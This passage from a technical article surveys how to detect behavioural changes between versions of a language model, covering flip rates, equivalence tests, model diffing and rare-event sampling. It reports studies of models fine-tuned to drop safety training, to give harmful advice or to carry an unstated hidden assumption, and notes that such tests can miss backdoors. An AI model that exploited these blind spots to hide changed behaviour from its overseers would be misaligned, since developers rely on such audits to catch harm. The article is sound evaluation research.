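| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 / 29.3% | +3.1 / 2.6% | +2.8 / 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 / 29.1% | +4.8 / 8.1% | +2.2 / 10.1% |
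| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 / 28.3% | +12.7 / 23.6% | +9.4 / 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 / 27.4% | +9.2 / 4.2% | +8.5 / 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 / 24.7% | +35.6 / 4.9% | +15.0 / 12.9% |

The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers an update loses. The Mistral update gained 12.7 points on GSM8K but got nearly a quarter of the questions the old model had answered correctly wrong. On a harder maths test, it gained 1.8 points and lost 248 of the old model's 449 correct answers.

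Some of these losses may not matter much. On GPQA, a four-option science test, the models were close to the 25 per cent accuracy of random guessing, so many of the old right answers were probably lucky. A model that guessed again at random would lose, on average, three quarters of its lucky answers. Keeping those answers would improve the flip rate but would not preserve any knowledge.

Sheng and Lu had the models answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may not apply to current large systems. Sheng and Lu also took one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. This makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't show how often a model would be right if it answered the same question many times.

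Instead of retraining, an operator could keep the old model and send it the questions that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending 10 per cent of questions to the old model. When they chose the questions on which the new model was least confident, they caught 40 per cent of the negative flips on GSM8K in the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.

In the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differed detected 30.8 per cent of the flips on MBPP. Accuracy did not improve, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The clearest net gain was 1.8 points, for the Gemma update on a programming test with only 17 flips. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so they could do worse on a new update. The operator also has to keep both models available.

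### Flips in preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model towards responses that people prefer. Many of its prompts have no single correct answer, so Zhu and colleagues count a negative flip when another model, acting as judge, rates the new response as worse than the old one. The flip rate depends heavily on the judge. For one trained model, it was 24.1 per cent with Llama 3 as judge, 39.9 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9 per cent with a reward model, which scores responses by predicted human preference.

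FlipGuard, Zhu and colleagues' method, changes the training loss to

preference loss − γ × A × ln p(y).

A is 1 when the old model appears to do better on a prompt and 0 otherwise. When A is 1, the added term raises p(y), the probability that the new model gives a target response y, and the weight γ sets how strongly.

The test for whether the old model did better depends on the training method. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so A is 1 if the old model gave the preferred response a clearly higher probability than the new model does, and y is that preferred response. PPO learns from a reward model's scores for the model's own responses, so A is 1 if the old model's response scored clearly higher than the new model's, and y is the old response. The DPO version therefore doesn't copy the old model's own responses, but the PPO version preserves any old mistake that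 the reward model scores highly.

Zhu and colleagues tested FlipGuard on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with four datasets and both training methods. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FlipGuard lowered the flip rate in all eight cases. The reductions were largest where ordinary DPO had made about half the responses worse. The rate fell from 48.2 to 23.1 per cent on summaries, and from 53.6 to 28.0 per cent on CVALUES, a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility.

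The win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model won, rose in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions were on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. With DPO on that dataset, the flip rate fell from 32.2 to 28.3 per cent, but the win rate also fell, from 50.0 to 44.1 per cent.

### Setting a limit on lost answers

The methods so far add a penalty to the loss, and nobody knows in advance how many flips will remain. A more direct approach is to optimise the new model subject to a limit:

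negative flip rate ≤ ε.

In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) credits this form to a 2021 paper by Yuqing Xie and colleagues, who then replaced the limit with a distillation penalty for training. Zhang applies the limit directly to a smaller kind of update, which teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

Zhang started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text. The fine-tuning used multiple-choice questions. The new method, ReFrain, does not change the fine-tuned model's weights. A linear classifier uses the model's scores for the first token of its answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang uses separate calibration questions to set the threshold as high as possible without losing more right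 answers than a preset limit allows.

The main test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. Zhang compared ReFrain with ordinary fine-tuning on abstention examples and with EmbLoRA, a LoRA method that also gives the model information about how well the image matches the text.

| Method | Right answers lost | Mistakes corrected | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
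| Starting model | – | – | 54.63% |
| ReFrain, no calibration losses | 0 | 0 | 61.94% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% limit | 8 | 0 | 74.05% |
| EmbLoRA | 62 | 41 | 64.65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 140 | 33 | 87.47% |

EmbLoRA lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but that is the net effect of 62 lost answers and 41 corrections. It lost 17 of the 57 answers that the earlier fine-tuning had corrected, or 30 per cent, but only 0.9 per cent of those that had been right all along. Recently corrected questions may simply be harder, but the result suggests that each update puts the gains of the previous one at particular risk.

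ReFrain can meet a limit on calibration data and still exceed it on other data. With a 1 per cent limit, it lost 1.24 per cent of the test answers. Zhang proves a guarantee only for the strictest setting, where the threshold is no higher than the lowest score of any right answer in the calibration data. Those data came from 183 groups of questions, each based on a different image. A new group can lose a right answer only if that answer scores lower than every right answer in the calibration data. If the groups are interchangeable, the chance that a new group contains such an answer is at most 1 in 184, or about 0.54 per cent. Across the 416 groups in the test, however, the chance of at least one loss could be as high as 69 per cent.

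ReFrain either keeps an old answer or replaces it with "none of the above". That replacement is always wrong on an answerable question, so ReFrain can't correct mistakes on these questions. In a second test, with 912 answerable questions about new images, ReFrain lost no right answers. EmbLoRA lost 7 but corrected 13 mistakes, which made it slightly more accurate on those questions, though the difference could be due to chance.

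## How are behavioural differences between two language models found?

Counting negative flips requires questions with known right answers, and many requests to a language model have none. Regression testing is easier for conventional software because each test has an expected output, and a single failure usually means that the new version has a bug.

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose both versions of a model pass a test 80 per cent of the time. If a developer runs each version once, there is a 16 per cent chance that the old one passes and the new one fails, even though their pass rates are the same. One practitioner quoted in *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that a single output from one model could also have come from the other.

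A prompt can have many acceptable answers. Two good summaries of an article may not share a sentence, so a test can't simply compare the updated model's text with the old model's. A test suite also covers only behaviour that somebody thought to list, so it can miss changes unrelated to the update's purpose.

### Running the same tests on both versions

The simplest method is to run both versions on a fixed set of prompts, grade the answers, and compare the results prompt by prompt. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, did this with five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023. The models labelled 1,000 general online comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic. Ma and colleagues wrote four prompts for the task and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update.

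Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the comparisons, but the results depended heavily on the data and the prompt. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by about 12 percentage points on the general comments and lowered it by about 17 on the GitHub discussions. Moving from the March to the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo lowered accuracy on the general comments from 76.7 to 67.1 per cent with the simplest prompt, but raised it from 73.3 to 77.4 per cent with a prompt that included two worked examples. Test results therefore apply to a particular combination of model and prompt, and developers need to keep track of both.

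About 11 per cent of individual answers went from right to wrong, so a rule that blocked an update after any failure would block almost every update. Overall accuracy, by contrast, can hide losses in one category. On GitHub, toxic discussions made up only 42.5 per cent of the data but 90 per cent of the new mistakes. Ma and colleagues recommend grouping tests into "slices", such as toxic comments about code, and failing an update only if the score on a slice drops by more than a set threshold.

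The choice of score also matters. Only 41 of the 1,000 general comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been 95.9 per cent accurate, more accurate than all 20 combinations of model and prompt. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

### Testing whether anything changed

A distribution-equality test checks whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same model, so the answers don't need to be marked right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for people who use an open model through a cloud service and want to know whether the provider has altered it without telling them.

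The test collects several outputs from each model for the same prompts. It measures the similarity of two outputs by counting the positions where they have the same token, and then calculates

distance = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between two models' outputs by comparing how similar outputs are within each model and across the two models. Suppose the reference model completes a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", and the updated model completes it with "a cat sat" and "a cat slept". If similarity is the number of positions where the words match, the two outputs from each model have a similarity of 2, and outputs from different models have an average similarity of 1.5. The distance is the sum of the two within-model similarities minus twice the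 cross-model average, which is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

One way to judge whether that distance is large is to shuffle the outputs into new groups and recalculate it. Here, grouping the outputs by their last word also gives a distance of 1, so these four outputs are no evidence of a change. With more outputs, the test can flag a change when the original distance is larger than in 95 per cent of the shuffles. It would then wrongly flag a change between two identical models only about 5 per cent of the time.

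Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantised or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and an average of ten outputs per prompt. The median statistical power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4 per cent. The test was much less sensitive to rounding from 32 to 16 bits. It detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

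"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. Measured by the distance between output distributions, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model.

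*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to AI agents by comparing how often two models choose each tool. If one model chooses a search engine 70 per cent of the time and a calculator 30 per cent, and the other chooses each 50 per cent of the time, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

Comparing text position by position can miss a change. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" equally often, and another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe" equally often. Each word appears at each position just as often in both models' answers, so the distance is zero on average, and collecting more outputs doesn't reveal the change.

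### Allowing for small changes

Developers know that an update changes a model, so they want to find out whether a particular behaviour has changed by more than they can accept. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each output between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. Their test raises an alarm if the distribution of scores has moved by more than a chosen tolerance.

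The test works like a series of bets that the change exceeds the tolerance, starting with a stake of 1. For each prompt, a small neural network φ, trained on the results from earlier prompts, takes the two models' scores, b and b′. The test then multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^τ,

where τ is the tolerance. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the change is within the tolerance, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

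Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.1 on every prompt. The alarm comes after 32 prompts with no tolerance and after 67 with a tolerance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the stake shrinks and the alarm never comes.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and tested ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected a change in toxicity in almost 80 per cent of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In another experiment, they set the tolerance to the difference that a change in sampling settings would cause, and the test still flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on other tasks. One of these, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately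 trained to refuse less.

This test needs a reliable score for the behaviour being tested, and some behaviours, such as deception, don't yet have one. Richter and colleagues also warn that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

### Describing what changed

A developer can't tell from an alarm what to fix. In the Llama audit, for example, an alarm could mean that a provider had quantised the model or had set it up incorrectly. Other methods therefore use a language model to compare the two versions' answers and describe the differences.

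Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, sort the prompts into groups by topic and collect answers from both models. For each group, a language model typically receives 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of a difference between the two models. A second language model, the judge, receives this description and scores answers to prompts that were not used to propose it, without being told which model wrote each answer. The description passes if the scores separate the two models well enough in a statistical test. The test corrects for the number of descriptions tried, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

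To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas, four times each, and excluded the prompts written to elicit the planted persona. In every run, at least one validated description matched the persona, and on average 65 per cent of the prompt groups produced a match. This was a fairly easy test, because such an instruction can affect almost every answer.

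They then examined three real updates. The first trained a Llama model on another model's reasoning. The second edited ten facts in a Llama model's weights. The third tried to make a Llama model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposed differences passed, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements about personality and values, BOLD contains text openings for the model to continue, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

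| Update | Persona (135 proposed) | BOLD (50 proposed) | TruthfulQA (15 proposed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. The model trained to forget Harry Potter gave incomplete or incorrect answers about people and other subjects slightly more often. Pope and colleagues take this model's zero on Persona as a sign that their method doesn't invent differences. Comparing a model with itself would be a better check, since nobody knows exactly what the unlearning changed.

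*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing behavioural differences between models. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar differences. The second, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into recognisable features. It then looks for features that appear more often with one model's answers. Neither method needs access to the weights of the models being compared.

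Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. One description of this behaviour applied to only 3.4 per cent of the fresh prompts but identified the right model every time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report frequency and accuracy separately. A combined score can be the same for a difference that appears in 10 per cent of answers and always identifies the right model as for one that appears in every answer but identifies the right model only 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The rarer difference could still be a serious safety problem.

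Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume the user was female. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, which came from real chatbot conversations. The methods instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

Kempf and colleagues also found undocumented differences between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one used more tables and mathematical notation, which they confirmed by counting. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

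### Errors by the judge

Descriptions of behavioural differences are unreliable unless they are tested on fresh data. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that looked for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as whether it wrote longer recipes in French than in English. When the systems relied on their own judgement, an estimated 40 to 95 per cent of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. Adding a statistical filter brought the false share close to the 10 per cent target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36 per cent on average. The study did not compare versions of a model, but a system that proposes differences between two versions can also report false ones.

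Even a blind test on fresh prompts depends on the judge. Random errors in its scores make a real difference harder to confirm, but they don't favour either model. A consistent bias can confirm a false description. For example, a judge that tends to rate long answers as more careful may wrongly confirm that the updated model is more careful when it only writes longer answers. Length can be a strong clue for the judge, since the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's 496.

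A description can also pass validation when only part of it is true. For example, "more formal and less honest" may distinguish two models that differ only in formality. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that validated descriptions often combine several differences, and that some of these may be inaccurate. A developer should therefore test each important claim separately, using a simple count where possible.

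### Looking for inputs that separate the versions

The results of all these methods depend on which prompts are used. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding and chat prompts. One way to address this is to search for the inputs on which two models differ most.

If both models' next-token probabilities are available, a program can measure how much they differ at every position in a text. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over tokens drawn from the reference model, where p and q are the probabilities that the reference and updated models assign to a token. Kempf and colleagues used it to find the tokens where two models' predictions differed most, but these tokens mainly reflected differences in formatting.

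A harmless change can produce a larger divergence than a dangerous one. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time and the updated model refuses it 50 per cent of the time. If the first token shows whether the model will refuse, the divergence at that token is about 0.37. Now suppose the reference model starts list items with a hyphen 99 per cent of the time and otherwise uses an asterisk, while the updated model reverses these proportions. The divergence is then about 4.5, twelve times as large.

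*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for groups of similar contexts in which one model predicts the text better than another. It finds very specific differences, such as the use of "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements. For image generators, *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives a language model two lists of prompts. For prompts on the first list, only one generator adds some unintended feature to its pictures, and on the second this difference doesn't appear. The language model then describes what the prompts on the first list have in common.

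Searching existing text can reveal only the disagreements that the text triggers. Pope and colleagues suggest using early results to choose new prompts where the differences seem larger, but leave this to future work. A developer would still need to test any difference found this way on fresh prompts. To estimate how often users would encounter it, they would also need a sample of ordinary prompts, because the search is designed to pick unusual ones.

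## How many samples does it take to notice a rare change?

A service that answers a million requests a day will show a one-in-a-million behaviour about once a day, but a test of a few thousand answers will almost certainly miss it. To tell whether an update has made the behaviour more common, a tester needs a random sample of ordinary requests, and the rarer the behaviour is, the larger the sample must be.

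### Seeing the behaviour once

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent answer, the chance that n answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs this to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A tester needs about 3 million answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. If a tester sees no occurrence in n answers, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, so a clean run of 10,000 answers only rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, if a behaviour has probability p, a sample far smaller than 1/p almost always contains no occurrences, and so can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

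Seeing the behaviour once doesn't show that the update caused it, because the reference model may do the same thing just as often.

### Telling two rates apart

Suppose the behaviour has probability p₁ in the updated model and p₂ in the reference model. A tester who draws n answers from each needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 per cent significance. z₂ depends on the statistical power and is 0.84 for 80 per cent.

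If the rate has risen from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the square bracket is about 0.0003, the denominator is 0.00000001, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, so the tester needs roughly 235,000 answers from each version. These should contain about 47 occurrences from the updated model and 23.5 from the reference model. The typical random error in the difference is √(47 + 23.5), or 8.4, so the expected gap of 23.5 is 2.8 times that error. If a one-in-a-million behaviour doubles in frequency, the tester needs a hundred times as many answers, or about 23.5 million per version.

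Testers usually check more than one behaviour. Testing 1,000 behaviours at 5 per cent significance would produce about 50 false alarms if the update had changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at 5 per cent or less. For 1,000 tests, this raises z₁ from 1.96 to 4.06.

| Rate in the reference model | Rate in the updated model | Answers per version, one behaviour | Answers per version, 1,000 behaviours |
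|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million | 50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 720,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 90,000 |

The correction increases the required sample size slowly as more behaviours are tested, because z₁ grows slowly. Compared with testing one behaviour, testing 1,000 triples the sample, and testing a million would multiply it by about five. The same answers can be used for every test, provided the prompts are suitable and there is a way to grade the answers.

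Grading errors are a bigger obstacle. If an automated judge found every real case but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers, it would raise about 235 false flags among 235,000 answers, ten times the number of real cases in the reference model. The tester would then be comparing flag rates of 12 and 11 in 10,000, which takes about 1.8 million answers per version instead of 235,000.

### Paired and sequential tests

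Giving both versions the same questions can remove much of the noise. McNemar's test compares the number of negative flips, b, with the number of positive flips, c. If neither kind is more likely than the other, b and c should be similar, and the test reports a change at 5 per cent significance when

(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

For example, suppose an update lowers a model's score on 1,000 questions from 80 to 78 per cent, with 60 answers becoming wrong and 40 becoming right. The statistic is 20²/100 = 4, so the test detects a change. If the tester treated the two runs as unrelated samples, the random error in the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, and a 2-point fall would be too small to detect.

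Pairing helps less with rare behaviours. If the two versions seldom show the behaviour on the same prompt, nearly every occurrence is a disagreement, and the paired test is about as noisy as the unpaired one. For the doubling above, pairing helps most when the updated model misbehaves on every prompt where the old model did, plus an equal number of new ones. The shared cases then cancel, and the test requires about 78,000 prompts instead of 235,000.

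Sequential tests save samples by stopping early when the change is large. If a tester instead runs an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19 per cent. The betting test that Richter and colleagues used for behavioural shifts keeps the rate at or below 5 per cent however often the tester checks.

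A simpler bet can test whether a rate has risen above a known value of 1 in 10,000. The stake again starts at 1, and the alarm sounds if it reaches 20. It doubles whenever the behaviour occurs and shrinks by about 0.01 per cent whenever it doesn't. If the true rate is now 1 in 100, the alarm sounds after about 500 answers on average, but if the rate is 2 in 10,000, the alarm takes roughly 85,000 answers. Stopping early therefore helps most with large changes, which are easy to detect anyway.

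### Proving that little has changed

A test may find no significant difference just because its sample was too small. To support a claim that an update did no harm, a developer needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is unacceptably large and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, from August 2026, audited how often published claims about compressed models meet this standard. The audit covered research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documents, and considered 17 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, of which 16 were eligible. None of the 16 came with an acceptable difference set in advance, or with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to repeat the comparison. Five gave too little information to assess numerically. With a uniform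 margin of 2 percentage points, 10 of the other 11 were based on enough questions by the audit's formula, and the result for the last depended on how many answers were assumed to have changed. The audit did not conclude that any of the claims were false.

It also compared 1,707 pairs of public test results, each pair covering an original model and its compressed version on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was 12 per cent. In 145 pairs the two scores were identical, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. Most of the public results could not establish either equivalence or a significant difference. Among newer compressed models from one vendor, 17 per cent of results proved equivalence within 2 points, 6 per cent showed a significant difference, and 78 per cent did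 neither.

The recommended test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin m and one to rule out a rise larger than m. If d is the share of questions that flip, the audit's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m².

With d = 0.12 and m = 0.02, this gives 1,855 questions. If the true difference is zero, that many questions give about 60 per cent power, not the 80 per cent the paper states, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Reaching 80 per cent means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises every required sample size by about 39 per cent.

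| Benchmark | Typical share of questions that flip | Questions needed, published | Questions needed, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All results together | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The audit's count of ten adequately sized evaluations could therefore be too high. Its argument for pairing still holds, because treating the two runs as independent samples would require about four times as many samples for a typical task.

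A controlled experiment in the same paper compared two methods of 4-bit quantisation on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods use a small sample of text to choose their rounding. Drawing a different sample from the same collection changed which method scored higher in five of the eight cases. In one of them, the two methods' average scores differed by only 0.58 points, although 17.7 per cent of the questions flipped. Changing only the rule for extracting the final number from a model's answers moved one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

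The paper recommends that developers declare a margin in advance, run the paired equivalence test, report the flips along with the change in accuracy, state the required sample size, and release the individual results. This would be a clear improvement for average accuracy, but a 2-point margin does not protect against rare behaviour. An update could introduce a harmful answer to one request in 100 and still pass. A smaller margin requires many more prompts. If each version shows a behaviour on 1 prompt in 10,000, and rarely on the same prompt, proving that its rate has moved by less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 170,000 paired prompts.

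### Why repeated samples from one prompt count for less

All these formulas assume independent answers. A tester can easily break that assumption by sampling many answers to each of a few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given prompt produces a behaviour. This probability can differ enormously between prompts.

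Suppose only one prompt in 1,000 can trigger a behaviour, and the behaviour appears in 10 per cent of answers to such a prompt, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who samples one answer to each of 30,000 different prompts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester who samples 10,000 answers to each of 100 prompts collects a million answers but has only a 9.5 per cent chance, because the 100 prompts probably don't include one that triggers the behaviour.

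Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures how much more alike answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts. In this example ρ is about 0.1 and k is 10,000, so the design effect is about 1,000, and the million answers give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Repeated sampling is still the right choice for questions about particular prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. When each model always chose its most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests, so a one-answer test would have rated them equally safe. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had answered 74.0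 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9 per cent.

The results also depended on wording. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another of the five models, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst of 25 rewordings. This is an extreme case picked from many, but it shows why even a precise rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a paraphrase.

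### Does it help that the versions are close?

Incremental randomized smoothing needs fewer samples when the two versions of a network are close, so closeness might help here too. The natural measure of closeness is the total variation distance between the two versions' outputs, which is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between the two versions' probabilities for that answer. It is also the largest difference between the versions in the probability of any set of answers. Since a behaviour is a set of answers, its rate can't change by more than this distance.

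If the total variation distance between the two versions' answers were tiny, no behaviour could become much more common, but small differences accumulate over a long answer. Suppose that, after any given text, the two versions' next-token probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.001. Adding this up over 500 tokens bounds the distance between whole answers at 0.5. We can get a slightly tighter bound by pairing the two versions' random choices so that they pick the same token at least 99.9 per cent of the time, as long as their texts have matched so far. Whole answers then match with probability at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61, so the distance is at most 0.39. As far as this bound shows, a behaviour that used to occur once in a million answers could now occur in 39 per cent of them. To guarantee that its frequency no more than doubles, the distance per token would have to be at most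 about two in a billion.

A limit on probability ratios would be far more useful. If no token's probability rises by more than a factor of 1.001, no 500-token answer becomes more than 1.001⁵⁰⁰, or 1.65, times as likely, and a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 1.65 in a million. But few updates are likely to meet such a limit. Raising one token's probability from one in a million to one in 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000 but changes the total variation distance by only about 0.001.

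A change is also harder to detect when the two versions are close. If the distance between their answers is ε, a test that uses n independent answers from the updated model can raise the probability of an alarm by at most nε above the false-alarm rate. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate therefore needs at least 0.75/ε answers to detect the change 80 per cent of the time, or 750,000 answers when ε is one in a million. This limit applies to every test that only samples answers to randomly chosen prompts, whatever statistic it uses. Detecting the change with fewer answers requires choosing the prompts deliberately or using the models' internal probabilities.

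### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses those probabilities. Instead of waiting for the original model to misbehave, the tester samples from an altered version that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each answer y that shows the behaviour counts as

p(y) / q(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and q(y) is the altered model's probability. Answers without the behaviour count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's rate.

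Suppose the altered model misbehaves in 10 per cent of its answers, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original. The original's estimated rate of misbehaviour is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the altered model, the typical error in that estimate would be about 13 per cent. Sampling the original directly would take more than 500,000 answers to get the same accuracy.

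Real savings are smaller because the ratios vary. The ratios multiply across tokens, so a consistent discrepancy of 1 per cent per token becomes a factor of 145 over 500 tokens. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest cases because, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests with none.

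Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 per cent. Their method trains the altered model with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Most of their tests used events whose probability they could calculate accurately another way, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the text. For events of this kind rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

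The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. That is impressive for so few samples, but the error is too large to show whether an update has doubled a rate.

The most dangerous failure is one that the samples don't reveal. Suppose a behaviour can arise in two ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million, and the altered model makes only the first way common. The samples will agree closely with each other, but the estimate will usually be half the true rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios they observe can't guarantee coverage of paths they haven't sampled.

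These papers estimate the rate for one model at a time, but the same formula could be used to check an update without generating new text. A tester who has saved 100 harmful answers from random sampling of the reference model can calculate how likely the updated model is to give each of them. If the ratio of new to old probability averages 3, the rate of that kind of answer has roughly tripled. This would work best when the versions are close, because the ratios then vary less. However, it can't reveal harmful answers that the reference model almost never gives, which are the ones a tester looking for a backdoor would most want to find.

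### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from untested prompts. They measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of prompts, take the ten highest, and extend the trend to a larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by a constant, where p is the highest elicitation probability to expect.

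For example, suppose the highest probability, p, is about 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk −ln p by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, p will be about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 prompts and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

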